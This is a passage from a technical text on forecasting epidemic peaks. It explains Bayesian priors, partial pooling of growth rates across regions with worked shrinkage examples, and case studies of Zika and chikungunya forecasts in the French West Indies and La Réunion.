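Osthus and colleagues' method can also be used where there are no past peaks, but the forecaster then has to assume a prior. Kobayashi, Sugasawa and colleagues (2020) did so in *Predicting Infection of COVID-19 in Japan*, using data from 1 March to 22 April 2020. They assumed that about 3% of the population would be infectious at the peak (standard deviation 2 percentage points) and that the peak would come around day 180, in late August (standard deviation 60 days). They fitted the model with three reporting fractions. The prior column below follows from their assumptions, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

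| | Prior | 5% reported | 10% reported | 20% reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak size (% of population) | 3.2 (0.3–7.0) | 4.5 (1.8–7.8) | 3.7 (1.0–7.0) | 3.3 (0.7–7.2) |
| Peak day | 181 (76–298) | 145 (102–225) | 161 (99–252) | 157 (91–265) |

With 20% reporting, 53 days of data barely changed the prior distribution for the peak size. The data narrowed the distribution for the peak date more, but its interval still spanned almost six months. Publishing the prior alongside the forecast is useful because it lets readers see how much the forecast depends on the data.

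Here too, a combined curve gives a lower peak. With 10% reporting, the curve of daily medians peaks at 2.7%, while the median of the individual peaks is 3.7%.

Kobayashi and colleagues describe their priors as "slightly non-informative" and meant to let the data determine the estimates. They checked that the observed data fell within the range of epidemics that the priors implied. But those data covered only the first 53 days, so the check could not test an assumption about day 180. The main forecast assumed that transmission would stay constant, but new reported cases in Japan had already peaked in mid-April as people cut their contacts.

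## Three weeks of cases in several regions: how pooling moves a peak date

A new disease has no past seasons to supply a prior, but it usually reaches several regions within a few weeks. Forecasters can then use data from regions with many cases to help predict the peak in regions with few. *Epidemia* recommends modeling regions jointly for this reason, since some have little good data early in an epidemic. A short formula shows how far partial pooling moves each region's estimate.

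### The shrinkage formula

Suppose that a forecaster has fitted each region separately. For region j, the estimated growth rate is r̂ⱼ, with a standard error of sⱼ. The simplest model for pooling these estimates uses two normal distributions:

$$\hat r_j \mid r_j \sim N(r_j,\ s_j^2), \qquad r_j \sim N(\mu,\ t^2).$$

The first describes how the estimate varies around the region's true growth rate, rⱼ. The second is the shared distribution, in which the true growth rates vary around a group mean μ with a standard deviation of t. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of rⱼ is proportional to

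$$\exp\left[-\frac{(\hat r_j - r_j)^2}{2s_j^2} - \frac{(r_j-\mu)^2}{2t^2}\right].$$

The density is highest where (r̂ⱼ − rⱼ)/sⱼ² equals (rⱼ − μ)/t². Solving for rⱼ gives the pooled estimate:

$$\tilde r_j = \hat r_j - \frac{s_j^2}{s_j^2+t^2}\,(\hat r_j-\mu).$$

The estimate moves a fraction s²/(s² + t²) of the way towards the group mean. The posterior is also normal, and its standard deviation, st/√(s² + t²), is smaller than both s and t. If t is zero, every region gets the group mean (complete pooling), and if t is very large, the regions keep their separate estimates.

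### Regions A and B

In this example, a group of regions has a mean growth rate of 0.18 per day and a t of 0.03. After three weeks of cases, region A has an estimated growth rate of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.06, and region B has 0.22 with a standard error of 0.015. If daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, those standard errors correspond to about 27 cases in A over the three weeks and 270 in B.

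A's estimate moves 80% of the way to the group mean, since 0.0036/(0.0036 + 0.0009) = 0.8, and ends at 0.204. B's estimate moves 20% of the way and ends at 0.212.

If the last day of data is day 0 and daily cases peak after growing by a further factor of e⁷, or about 1,100, a growth rate of r puts the peak on day 7/r. Pooling moves A's peak from day 23 to day 34, and B's from day 32 to day 33. A peaks more than a week before B in the separate fits but a day after B in the pooled fit.

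This peak rule simplifies the earlier formula for the simulated city's peak date by replacing the bracket with 7. The bracket's value differs between regions because it depends on the population, the reporting fraction, current cases and R0. The rule also assumes that the forecaster knows the current number of cases exactly and that transmission stays constant.

Pooling narrows the 95% interval for A's growth rate by more than half, from 0.18–0.42 to 0.15–0.26. The interval for the peak date hardly narrows, from days 17–38 to days 27–46, because pooling also lowers the estimated growth rate, and at a lower rate the same error in that rate shifts the peak by more days.

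The results depend heavily on t, as the following table shows.

| t | A's growth rate | A's peak | B's growth rate | B's peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (complete pooling) | 0.180 | day 39 | 0.180 | day 39 |
| 0.015 | 0.187 | day 37 | 0.200 | day 35 |
| 0.03 | 0.204 | day 34 | 0.212 | day 33 |
| 0.06 | 0.240 | day 29 | 0.218 | day 32 |
| No pooling | 0.300 | day 23 | 0.220 | day 32 |

Region A's case counts are the same in every row, yet its forecast peak moves by 16 days. A prior on t is therefore also an assumption about when A will peak, even though t describes all the regions equally.

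### Estimating the spread between regions

Forecasters rarely know μ and t. *Hierarchical models*, a set of course notes, lists three options: fix them in advance, estimate them from the data, or give them a probability distribution. A forecaster who fixes them might use past outbreaks, as in the Zika forecasts described below. This still shrinks each region's estimate, but one region's data don't affect another region's estimate.

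Empirical Bayes estimates μ and t from the regions and then treats the estimates as known. Combining the two normal distributions shows that the estimates r̂ⱼ vary around μ with variance t² + sⱼ². They scatter more than the true growth rates do, because each contains an error of its own. Subtracting the variance of those errors leaves an estimate of t²:

$$\hat t^2 = \text{average of } \left[(\hat r_j-\hat\mu)^2 - s_j^2\right].$$

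Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, use a version of this that can give more weight to the more precise estimates. Suppose the estimates from ten other regions average 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between them and a standard error of 0.04 each. Then t² is 0.0025 − 0.0016 = 0.0009, and t is 0.03.

Ten regions determine t only roughly. The total variance is estimated at 0.0025, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0012 to 0.0083, so t could be between 0 and 0.08. A's peak could then fall between day 27 and day 39, even before allowing for the error in A's own estimate. With 100 such regions, t would lie between about 0.02 and 0.04, and A's peak between day 32 and day 37.

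Bouranis, Barmpounakis and colleagues (2025), in *Exchangeable Gaussian Processes with application to epidemics*, found similar uncertainty in a more elaborate model, which pools whole curves instead of single growth rates. They repeatedly simulated ten related series in which a common pattern accounted for 67% of the variance. The middle 95% of their empirical Bayes estimates of that share ranged from 31% to 82%. Pooling still reduced the average forecast error by about 3% compared with separate fits, and barely increased it when the simulated series were unrelated. In their full Bayesian fit to chikungunya outbreaks in five parts of French Polynesia, an estimated 51% of the variation in transmission was shared, but the 95% interval ran from 9% to 84%, so the five outbreaks did little to narrow down how much information the islands should share.

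An empirical Bayes estimate of t can also be zero. If the ten regional estimates had a standard deviation of 0.04 or less, the formula would attribute all the variation between them to error and give every region the group mean. For point estimates, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018) describes a gamma prior that keeps t above zero but lets it come arbitrarily close if the data support a value near zero.

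A full hierarchical model gives μ and t their own priors and averages the forecast over their plausible values. With flat priors on both, a fit to A and the ten other regions puts A's median peak at day 33, with a 95% interval from day 22 to day 45. Empirical Bayes gave a median of day 34 and an interval from day 27 to day 46. The full model's interval starts five days earlier because it allows for a large t, in which case A's growth could be almost as fast as the estimate from its own cases alone.

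Two long-established corrections widen empirical Bayes intervals to allow for the error in t. One imitates a full Bayesian posterior, and the other uses simulated datasets. Hoff (2022) describes both in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals* and notes that applied work typically ignores this error.

Full Bayes has its own difficulty, which is choosing a prior for t. In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2006) shows that this choice matters most when there are few groups or t is close to zero. A flat prior on the logarithm of t puts infinite weight near zero, and because data can never rule out a t of exactly zero, it does not produce a valid posterior. A flat prior on t itself works with three or more groups, but Gelman worries that with four or five it will overestimate t and so pool too little. When groups are few, he recommends a half-t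 distribution, the positive half of a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, which favours moderate values without excluding large ones. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) uses a half-normal prior, which has lighter tails, but it has at least 100 sites from which to estimate the spread.

For A and B, a forecaster could choose the scale of such a prior based on how much growth rates differed between regions in earlier epidemics. A scale that looks harmless in other fields may be far too wide here. For example, a half-normal prior with a scale of 1 puts 95% probability on t being above 0.06, which amounts to assuming in advance that A should be pooled by less than half.

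### Regions unlike the rest

Pooling improves estimates on average across regions, but it can make the estimate for an unusual region worse. Suppose A's true growth rate is 0.24, two standard deviations above the group mean. Over many repeats of A's first three weeks, the empirical Bayes 95% interval would contain 0.24 only 65% of the time. If the true rate were 0.30, the interval would almost never contain it. Hoff notes more generally that coverage for a group far from the others can approach zero, and that the outlying groups are often those of most concern. A region where an epidemic is growing unusually fast is one example.

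Average coverage across regions can also fall below the nominal 95% if the true growth rates are not normally distributed. Armstrong and colleagues show that it can be as low as 74%. The risk is greatest when pooling is strong. Their rule of thumb is that coverage falls by less than five percentage points if a region's own data have a weight of at least 0.3. B meets this threshold with a weight of 0.8. A's weight is 0.2, and their formula gives a worst-case coverage of about 88% for a region with that weight. They propose wider intervals that keep average coverage at 95% or more whatever the shape of the distribution, if there are enough regions.

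A forecaster who needs the stated coverage in every region can use an interval that Hoff describes, which uses data from the other regions only to reduce its width. In a survey of household radon in 82 Minnesota counties, ordinary intervals were 30% wider than these on average. These intervals protect unusual regions, but they offer a smaller gain than shrinkage.

### Which regions to pool, and at what date

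The shared distribution treats the regions as exchangeable, which means that swapping the regions' names would not change the joint prior for their growth rates. That is, before looking at the cases, the forecaster has no reason to expect faster growth in one named region than in another. The regions need not be alike, and Bouranis and colleagues point out that regions with unrelated epidemics can also be exchangeable.

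Specific knowledge about a region breaks the assumption that the regions are exchangeable. *Modelos Jerarquicos*, a set of notes on hierarchical models, gives the example of divorce rates in eight US states, which are no longer exchangeable once someone knows which rate is Nevada's, because Nevada's was unusually high. Similarly, a forecaster may know that region A is a dense city and the others are mostly rural.

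The usual solution is to let the group mean depend on such characteristics, so that the model shrinks A's growth rate towards the value expected for a dense city. If that value were 0.26, with t still at 0.03, A's pooled growth rate would rise from 0.204 to 0.268, and its forecast peak would move from day 34 to day 26. The reason for treating A differently has to come from outside the case counts, because a forecaster who singles out A for its fast-growing cases uses the same data twice and undoes the pooling.

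Regions also have to be compared at the same stage of their epidemics. In an SIR epidemic with a β of 0.40 and a γ of 0.20 per day, prevalence initially grows at 0.20 per day, but at only 0.12 per day once a fifth of the population has been infected. If one region is several weeks ahead of another, their growth rates on the same calendar date will differ even if transmission is identical. Pooling by date would treat this as a real difference between the regions, which would inflate t, and would also lower the younger epidemic's estimated growth rate.

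Forecasters therefore often align regions by epidemic age. *Epidemia* lets each region have its own start date. *Frequentist Inference for Semi-mechanistic Epidemic Models with Interventions* (Bong, Ventura and Wasserman, 2023) starts each US state's series 30 days before its tenth COVID-19 death. Such thresholds are imperfect because they depend on reporting. If cases grow at 0.20 per day, a region that reports half the share of infections that an otherwise identical region does will reach its tenth reported case about 3.5 days later.

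Some causes of change, such as a national lockdown, a school holiday or the weather, follow the calendar rather than the age of a region's epidemic. A lockdown may start in the second week of one region's epidemic and the sixth week of another's. A model can handle this by tying the number of people already infected to epidemic age and changes in transmission to the calendar date.

### What pooling cannot supply

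Pooling reduces errors that differ from region to region, because these tend to cancel out, but it doesn't reduce an error that all the regions share. If testing expands by 3% a day everywhere and the true mean growth rate of infections is 0.15, the regional estimates will average about 0.18, and the forecast peak for a typical region will be day 39 instead of day 47. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of their average is 0.016 with ten regions and 0.005 with 100. The 95% interval just includes the true value with ten regions (0.15 to 0.21) but excludes it with 100 (0.17 to 0.19). Adding the same amount to every estimate doesn't change the spread between regions, so the spread can't be used to detect the error.

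The reporting fraction presents a similar problem. If no region's data can distinguish low reporting from high, the pooled data can't either. A hierarchical model will still produce a posterior for the average reporting fraction, but that posterior will come from the prior. Bong and colleagues warn that when the data cannot identify a parameter, the prior drives the result even with infinite data, and the user may not notice.

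Suppose the e⁷ in the peak rule is based on 50% reporting, but every region reports only 5%. Reported cases can then grow by a factor of only about e^4.7 before they peak, because ten times as many people have already been infected as 50% reporting would imply. Region A would peak on day 23 instead of day 34, and region B on day 22 instead of day 33, each at about a tenth of the forecast height. This error moves A's peak as far as pooling did, and B's much further.

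Pooling can help estimate the reporting fraction if some regions have already peaked. In the simulated city of one million with an R0 of 2, where almost everyone was susceptible at the start, new infections peaked at 35,000 a day. If a real region of the same size and growth rate peaked at 1,750 reported cases a day, the forecaster could infer that reporting and prior immunity together reduced the reported peak to 5% of the simulated one, and use that percentage in the prior for regions where cases are still rising.

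The inference assumes that the two regions have similar testing and immunity, and that the first one peaked because it was running out of susceptible people. If it peaked because people stayed at home, the model's estimate of the reporting rate would be too low, much as it was in the early fits to Switzerland's first COVID-19 wave. Regions that peak early may also be unusual, perhaps because their epidemics grew faster or their governments acted sooner. A forecaster who relies only on them risks predicting peaks too early in other regions.

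### A simulation with 100 regions

Bong and colleagues tested pooled intervals against known true values by simulating epidemics in 100 regions. They used a renewal model, which calculates each day's infections from earlier ones and the current reproduction number. The data were daily deaths over 120 days instead of cases over three weeks. Each region had three unknowns: its initial number of infections, its reproduction number before a control measure, and the effect of that measure.

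They fitted the regions with two methods. The first fitted each region by maximum likelihood and then shrank the estimates with an empirical Bayes formula, with intervals based on the method of Armstrong and colleagues. The second was a Bayesian hierarchical model with priors that other researchers had used for COVID-19 in European countries. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true values.

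| How the true values varied between regions | Empirical Bayes | Bayesian hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of each other | 92% | 91% |
| Higher initial transmission went with a larger effect of the measure | 98% | 62% |
| Two clusters of regions, with the same link inside each | 95% | 34% |

The two methods did equally well when the unknowns were independent, as the hierarchical model assumed. In the second scenario, the correlation between initial transmission and the effect of the measure was −0.93 (the effect is a negative number). The empirical Bayes method estimated this correlation from the regions and used it to shrink the regional estimates. The hierarchical model had independent distributions for the two quantities, so it pulled the regional estimates towards combinations that did not occur.

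The correlation matters for peaks because the two quantities together determine whether an epidemic stops growing. With the means and variances of the first two scenarios, the reproduction number stays above 1 after the control measure in about 35% of regions if the quantities are independent, but in 7% with the correlation. A forecaster who assumed independence would therefore expect five times as many regions to have no peak after the measure, even with the right average and spread for each quantity.

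Bong and colleagues used the same priors in all three scenarios, so a change of prior cannot explain why coverage fell. They also meant to keep the mean and variance of each unknown the same, but the published values give larger variances in the scenario with two clusters. The larger variances may explain some of the fall to 34%.

The priors also gave only about a 1% probability to an average effect as strong as the true one in the simulated regions. The intervals still had 91% coverage in the first scenario, so this mismatch alone did not cause poor coverage, though it may have made the missing correlation more harmful.

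The experiment is therefore better evidence against assuming independence than against full Bayesian models. Hierarchical models can also estimate correlations. *Epidemia* lets the user put a prior on the whole covariance matrix of the pooled parameters, and *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* uses a standard single-parameter prior for correlations. Such a prior would suit the second scenario. The third might also need a shared distribution with two modes.

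Bong and colleagues accept that better priors would presumably improve the Bayesian coverage, but say such priors would be hard to design in advance. Their analysis of deaths in 30 US states supports this. Their first attempt at vaguer priors gave effects about six times as large as those from maximum likelihood, and they adjusted the priors until the two were closer. Simulating epidemics from the shared distribution before fitting might have exposed some of these problems, including the proportion of regions with no peak.

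The experiment also doesn't show that empirical Bayes would work as well early in an epidemic. The method's guarantee applies to the average across many regions, each with a long enough series for its estimate to be roughly normal. A forecaster with ten regions and three weeks of cases has too few regions and too short a series for this guarantee to apply. In a region like A, with 27 cases, even the standard error in the shrinkage formula is uncertain.

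## Zika in the French West Indies: priors from earlier epidemics

An earlier epidemic in the same place can reveal the reporting fraction, even if it was a different disease, whereas pooling regions where cases are all still rising does not. Zika began to spread in Guadeloupe, Martinique and Saint-Martin in December 2015, about two years after chikungunya. The mosquito *Aedes aegypti* transmits both viruses, almost nobody on the islands was immune to either virus before its epidemic, and the same networks of general practitioners reported the cases. Riou, Poletto and Boëlle built priors for Zika from the chikungunya epidemics and tested how much these priors would have improved the forecasts in *Improving early epidemiological assessment of emerging Aedes-transmitted epidemics using historical data* (2018).

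### Where the reporting fraction enters the model

The model is a discrete-time SIR model with weekly steps. If Oₜ is the number of cases reported in week t, then

$$O_t \sim \text{NegBin}\left(R_0\,\frac{S_t}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{5} w_n O_{t-n},\ \phi\right), \qquad S_t = N - \frac{1}{\rho}\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} O_k.$$

The weights wₙ describe the serial interval, which is the time between symptoms starting in one person and in someone infected from them through a mosquito. Riou and colleagues calculated it from published data on the viruses and the mosquito, assuming a constant 28°C. Its mean is 2.5 weeks for Zika and 1.6 weeks for chikungunya. The parameter φ controls how much the counts scatter. The two remaining unknowns, R0 and the reporting fraction ρ, shape the epidemic.

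Both sides of the first equation count reported cases, so ρ cancels out and affects only the number of people still susceptible. As in the simulated city, the early counts therefore contain little information about ρ. When reported cases reach 1% of an island's population, the next week's expected counts under reporting rates of 25% and 50% differ by only 2%. At 5% of the population, they differ by about 12%, but the peak is then close. R0, however, affects the expected count from the first week.

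### From chikungunya to Zika

Riou and colleagues built their priors in three steps:

1. They fitted the chikungunya epidemics of 2013–2015 on the three islands with a hierarchical model. Each island had its own R0 and reporting fraction, drawn from shared distributions.
2. They fitted the Zika and chikungunya epidemics in six islands and archipelagoes of French Polynesia, and estimated how R0 and the reporting fraction for Zika compared with those for chikungunya.
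3. They multiplied the West Indian chikungunya values by the Polynesian ratios, carrying the uncertainty in both through to the result.

*A comparative analysis of Chikungunya and Zika transmission* (Riou, Poletto and Boëlle, 2017) estimated these ratios in an earlier joint analysis of 18 outbreaks. It found that Zika was 1.04 times as transmissible as chikungunya in the same place (95% interval 0.97 to 1.13). The average reporting fraction was 40% for chikungunya and 19% for Zika, probably because far more Zika infections cause no symptoms. A forecaster can therefore use an island's chikungunya R0 for Zika almost unchanged, but has to roughly halve the reporting fraction. The analysis included the West Indian Zika outbreaks, so using its ratios to forecast them would have been circular. The later study avoided this by taking the ratios from Polynesia alone.

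The local prior for an island uses the chikungunya estimates for that island. The regional prior uses the shared distribution, so it describes a typical island of the French West Indies and would suit an island with no earlier epidemic of its own. The non-informative prior uses no past data. It gives R0 an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 and makes every reporting fraction from 0 to 100% equally likely.

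| Prior | R0 | Reporting fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Non-informative | 0.1–18 | 2.5–97.5% |
| Regional | 0.5–2.5 | 0–30% |
| Local, Guadeloupe | close to 1.5 | close to 19% |
| Local, Martinique | close to 1.3 | 20–40% |
| Local, Saint-Martin | 1.0–1.8 | 3–39% |

The regional prior is wide partly because three islands are too few to estimate well how much islands differ, which was also the difficulty in estimating t for regions A and B. The prior even includes values of R0 below 1, at which no epidemic could have started.

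### Forecasts made before the peak

Riou and colleagues refitted the model every week, starting with five weeks of data, and simulated 16,000 possible continuations of the epidemic each time. The table compares the forecasts made before the peak with what happened. Each cell gives the average and, in brackets, the range over all islands and forecast weeks.

| | Non-informative | Regional | Local |
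|---|---|---|---|
| Final size, relative to actual | 3.3 (0.2 to 5.8) | 1.7 (0.4 to 3.3) | 1.1 (0.4 to 1.5) |
| Upper bound for peak weekly cases, relative to actual peak | 15.3 (2.0 to 63.1) | 7.5 (3.0 to 25.5) | 2.4 (1.3 to 3.9) |
| Error in peak date (months, positive if too late) | +1.0 (−3.4 to +3.9) | +0.7 (−2.1 to +2.8) | +0.9 (−1.1 to +3.2) |
| Duration of high activity, relative to actual | 1.3 (0.1 to 2.6) | 1.2 (0.7 to 2.0) | 1.1 (0.9 to 1.7) |

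The second row uses an upper bound on the peak, not a central forecast. Riou and colleagues drew a band meant to contain 95% of whole epidemic curves and took the highest point of its upper edge, because hospitals need enough capacity for a bad outcome. A good upper bound should nearly always be above the actual peak, as it was here with all three priors. A forecaster who was right on average, but uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, would have a ratio of about 2, so the local prior's 2.4 does not mean that it overestimated the peak by 140%.

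With the non-informative prior, the upper bound was too high to be useful. Weekly cases peaked at 4.8 per 1,000 people in Martinique and Saint-Martin and 6.9 in Guadeloupe. The worst bound in the study was 63 times the actual peak, which would mean at least 30% of an island's population seeing a doctor with Zika in one week. For Martinique, where the peak was about 1,850 cases, the average ratios of bound to peak correspond to bounds of 28,000, 14,000 and 4,400 cases a week.

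The non-informative forecasts also changed abruptly from week to week. On 7 February 2016, the forecast for Martinique was 105,000 total reported cases, with a 95% interval from 5,300 to 340,000. A week later it was 8,100, with an interval from 5,700 to 13,700. The island eventually reported 37,400 cases. The first interval was too wide to help with planning, and the second was far below the final count. The local prior gave a forecast of 47,200 on 7 February, with an interval from 20,900 to 71,100.

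Part of the 3.3 arises because the study uses the mean final size of the simulated epidemics as its forecast. A few very large epidemics can pull the mean far above the median. The non-informative prior allows many such epidemics, so its median forecasts were probably less exaggerated.

### Why size improved more than the date

The estimates of R0 soon agreed under all three priors, but in Guadeloupe the estimates of the reporting fraction converged only after the peak. In Martinique and Saint-Martin, the 95% interval for the reporting fraction under the non-informative prior still ran from roughly 20% to 80% when the epidemic was over. Riou and colleagues also tried an informative prior on the reporting fraction alone, which improved the forecasts about as much as informative priors on both parameters.

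Once R0 is known, the total number of reported cases is proportional to the reporting fraction. In a standard SIR model, the share A of the population that is eventually infected satisfies

$$A = 1 - e^{-R_0 A}.$$

For an R0 of 1.3, the share of the population infected, A, is 42%. Martinique has about 385,000 people, so it would report about 41,000 cases if 25% of infections were reported, 81,000 if 50% were and 163,000 if all were. The local prior's range for the reporting rate, 20% to 40%, gives 33,000 to 65,000 cases, which accounts for most of the published interval.

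By the same calculation, a total of 8,100 cases corresponds to 5% reporting, which suggests an explanation for the non-informative forecast in February. A week of weaker growth probably made it look as if the island was running out of susceptible people, which could happen so early only if doctors were reporting a very small share of infections. San Francisco's case counts had the same two possible explanations. The local prior made 5% reporting very unlikely in Martinique, because doctors there had reported a much larger share of chikungunya infections.

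The date depends on the reporting fraction too, but less directly. If the fraction doubles, the same case counts imply half as many infections, so the epidemic has to double once more before it peaks. For a serial interval with a gamma distribution, a mean of 2.5 weeks and a standard deviation of 0.7, the weekly growth rate r satisfies

$$R_0 \approx (1 + 0.196\,r)^{12.8}.$$

An R0 of 1.5 gives a doubling time of about four weeks, and an R0 of 1.3 about six and a half. Doubling the reporting fraction therefore doubles the forecast size and delays the peak by four to six weeks. In the simulated city, where cases doubled every three and a half days, even a tenfold error moved the peak by less than two weeks.

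A better estimate of the reporting fraction should therefore also have improved the forecast date of the peak, and to some extent it did. The average error barely changed, but forecasts that are too early and too late cancel out in an average. The range of errors shrank from 7.3 months with the non-informative prior to 4.3 months with the local one, which is still far too wide for a hospital to know when to expect the peak.

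Better priors on R0 and reporting probably cannot correct much of the remaining error. The forecasts assumed constant transmission, but when R0 is close to 1, small changes in transmission have large effects on growth. With an R0 of 1.3, a 10% fall in transmission would lengthen the doubling time from six and a half weeks to eleven. In a 2017 analysis, Riou and colleagues found that an extra centimetre of rain a week reduced transmission by about 10% within two weeks, then raised it by 20% to 40% a few weeks later. However, rainfall varied less in the West Indies than in Polynesia, and including it made little difference to the fit for the West Indies.

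Chance also affects the timing of an epidemic's peak more than its size. In *Predictability of infectious disease outbreak severity*, Meyer, Mendoza Guerrero and colleagues (2025) fitted a detailed transmission model to 86 chikungunya outbreaks and used it to simulate new ones. Chance accounted for 34% of the variance in the time from the start of an outbreak to its peak, but only 6% in peak weekly incidence. Their populations had at most 150,000 people, and their simulations started from a handful of infections. The Zika forecasters had at least five weeks of counts. Some of the random delay had already happened by then, so chance probably mattered less for them than the 34% suggests.

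### Why the same island was the best guide

Meyer and colleagues also attributed 41% of the variance in peak incidence to the size of a population and how its households are spread out. A forecaster cannot infer this effect from R0, and an SIR model that assumes even mixing ignores it. Such models can overestimate an epidemic's size, as with the 2005–06 chikungunya epidemic on La Réunion, a French island in the Indian Ocean. Boer, Vondeling and colleagues (2025) report in *Modeling Outbreak Prediction and the Impact of Emergency Vaccination* that researchers later calculated an R0 of 3.7 and an expected attack rate of 73%, but only 38% of the population had been infected.

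This may be one reason the local priors worked so well. Riou and colleagues' model estimates the reporting fraction by comparing reported cases with the number of infections it predicts. If uneven mixing protects part of an island's population, the model predicts too many infections and its estimate of the reporting fraction is too low. A forecast for the next epidemic on that island can still be right because the two errors cancel. The estimate would be misleading if applied to an island with a different layout, or if used to measure what fraction of infections doctors report.

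Guadeloupe and Martinique show how much epidemics can differ between neighbouring islands. Both reported chikungunya cases in about a fifth of their populations, but the 2017 analysis estimated that 66% of people had been infected in Guadeloupe and 45% in Martinique. Zika then followed a similar pattern, with a delayed but steeper rise in Guadeloupe. These local differences can last for decades. Riou and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.62 between the reproduction numbers of the 1889 and 1918 influenza pandemics in the same US cities. The earlier pandemic is therefore a useful guide to the later one, although it leaves more than half of the variation between cities in 1918 unexplained.

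A forecaster with no past epidemic to draw on might try to predict R0 from climate and other local conditions. Meyer and colleagues compared more than 60,000 statistical models that did so for chikungunya. The best of them explained a median of 18% of the variance in R0 on outbreaks held back for testing.

### What a badly chosen epidemic would do

Riou and colleagues found that a Zika prior for early 2016 forecast poorly when it was taken directly from the Zika outbreaks in French Polynesia two years before. A prior taken from West Indian chikungunya also forecast poorly when it wasn't adjusted for the difference between the diseases.

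A wrong prior on the reporting rate can distort the forecast for longer than a wrong prior on R0. The average R0 for Zika in the 2017 analysis, which came mostly from Polynesian islands, was 1.88. At that value, 76% of the population would be infected, compared with 42% at an R0 of 1.3. *Structure in the variability of the basic reproductive number (R0)* gives estimates from 1.5 to 4.1 for Zika on Pacific islands. But the case counts carry information about R0 from the start, so they will correct a wrong prior on it within weeks unless the prior is very narrow. If a forecaster assumes 40% reporting because that was the average for chikungunya, but the true figure for Zika is 20%, the forecast will be twice as high as it should be and may stay that way until after the peak.

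During the epidemic, Andronico and colleagues used Polynesian data to forecast how many people in Martinique would need intensive care for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that can follow Zika. They describe this work in *Real-time assessment of Health-Care Requirements during the Zika virus epidemic in Martinique* (2017). Riou and colleagues report that the group found its Polynesian prior inaccurate early in the epidemic. A few weeks of local data showed that Martinique would have far fewer cases of the syndrome than a simple extrapolation suggested, and the group correctly predicted that eight intensive-care beds and seven ventilators would suffice. The group called for timely studies of the share of infected people who seek care, a quantity that the chikungunya epidemics helped to estimate.

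Riou and colleagues decided which past epidemics were comparable after they knew how the Zika epidemics had ended, and they tested the alternative priors on those same three outbreaks. A forecaster could still have built the local priors in time, because all the data behind them existed before Zika arrived. The many weekly forecasts add less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, since successive forecasts for an island share most of their data and have the same outcome. An average ratio of 1.1 across three islands does not establish that local priors are unbiased elsewhere.

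Riou and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were also unusually favourable, since the two diseases were similar and arrived two years apart, with no prior immunity and no change in surveillance. They suggest using the same approach for other viruses that *Aedes* mosquitoes carry, such as Mayaro, if the similarities hold. The similarities may not hold even for another chikungunya outbreak. The 2025 outbreak in Foshan, China, had an estimated R0 of 16.3 and a doubling time of 3.5 days, according to studies cited in *Predictive association between control measures and chikungunya fever incidence*. The R0 depends on the assumed interval between infections. With a mean interval of ten days, the median in Meyer and colleagues' outbreaks, that doubling time implies an R0 of at most 7.2. Both values are far outside the regional prior for the West Indies.

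### Sharing the course of transmission

Riou and colleagues let islands share information about the level of transmission but held that level constant during each epidemic. Bouranis and colleagues reanalysed the chikungunya outbreaks with a model in which transmission changes over time and the islands may partly share the changes. Apart from the effect of rainfall, the logarithm of the transmission rate on island s is

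$$x_s(t) = \mu(t) + D_s(t),$$

where μ is a curve common to the whole group of islands and D is the island's own departure from it. Both are Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over whole curves. If the two parts have variances σ_μ² and σ_D², the shared fraction of the variation is σ_μ²/(σ_μ² + σ_D²). At 0 the islands' curves are unrelated, and at 1 they are identical.

This fraction was 51% in French Polynesia, with a very wide interval, but only 8% in the French West Indies, with a 95% interval from 0 to 29%. The course of chikungunya on one West Indian island was thus a weak predictor of its course on another, which is consistent with local priors working better than regional ones for Zika. This is only indirect evidence, because two islands can have similar values of R0 even if their transmission rises and falls at different times.

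Allowing transmission to vary improved the fit greatly, but sharing that variation across islands did not clearly help. An approximate test scored each model on how well it predicted each week's count from the others, with lower scores being better. On the Polynesian data, constant island effects scored 1,028, separate curves 749 and partly shared curves 746. The last two scores differ by less than the standard error. Because the test measures how well a model fills gaps in the data from a finished epidemic, it does not show whether either kind of curve would have predicted a peak.

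The published equations also subtract only reported cases from the susceptible population. Guadeloupe reported chikungunya in 20% of its people, so the model leaves 80% susceptible at the end, whereas the 2017 analysis implies 34%. Some of the fall in transmission that Bouranis and colleagues estimate for Guadeloupe and Martinique may therefore be due to growing immunity. A forecaster using such a transmission curve as a prior would have to separate immunity from other causes of the fall.

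### La Réunion in 2025

La Réunion had a chikungunya epidemic in 2005–06, and the disease returned in August 2024. Boer and colleagues, some of whom worked for the vaccine maker Valneva, forecast the new outbreak's course from data up to 23 February 2025, when the island had reported about 1,745 cases. They used the earlier epidemic informally, fixing certain values instead of fitting a prior to it. They assumed that 20% of people were still immune and that the outbreak would end in July, as the previous one had. They also assumed a mid-May peak, based on expert opinion, and had the model's mosquito biting rate follow its recent trend until then.

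In February, Le Quotidien du Médecin (2025) reported that the infectious disease specialist Émilie Mosnier also expected a peak in May. It later reported projections of a peak in late April. The epidemic peaked in the week of 14 April, according to Santé publique France's *Surveillance épidémiologique du chikungunya* (2025). Boer and colleagues' median forecast was within 15% of the reported cases for the first six weeks after their data ended. Those weeks all came before the peak, so comparing the forecast with their case counts could not show that the assumed peak date was a month too late.

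The forecast total was about 246,500 infections if mosquito control improved by 10%, and 108,000 if it improved by 20%. Laboratories confirmed 54,250 cases. Santé publique France's *Résultats de l'enquête de séroprévalence du chikungunya à La Réunion, 2025* (2025) found antibodies in 66% of the population and attributed 46 percentage points of that to the new epidemic. In a population of about 896,000, that is roughly 410,000 infections. The larger forecast was four and a half times the number of confirmed cases but only 60% of the number of infections. Boer and colleagues had fitted their model to reported cases as if these were all the infections, so it did not distinguish between the two.

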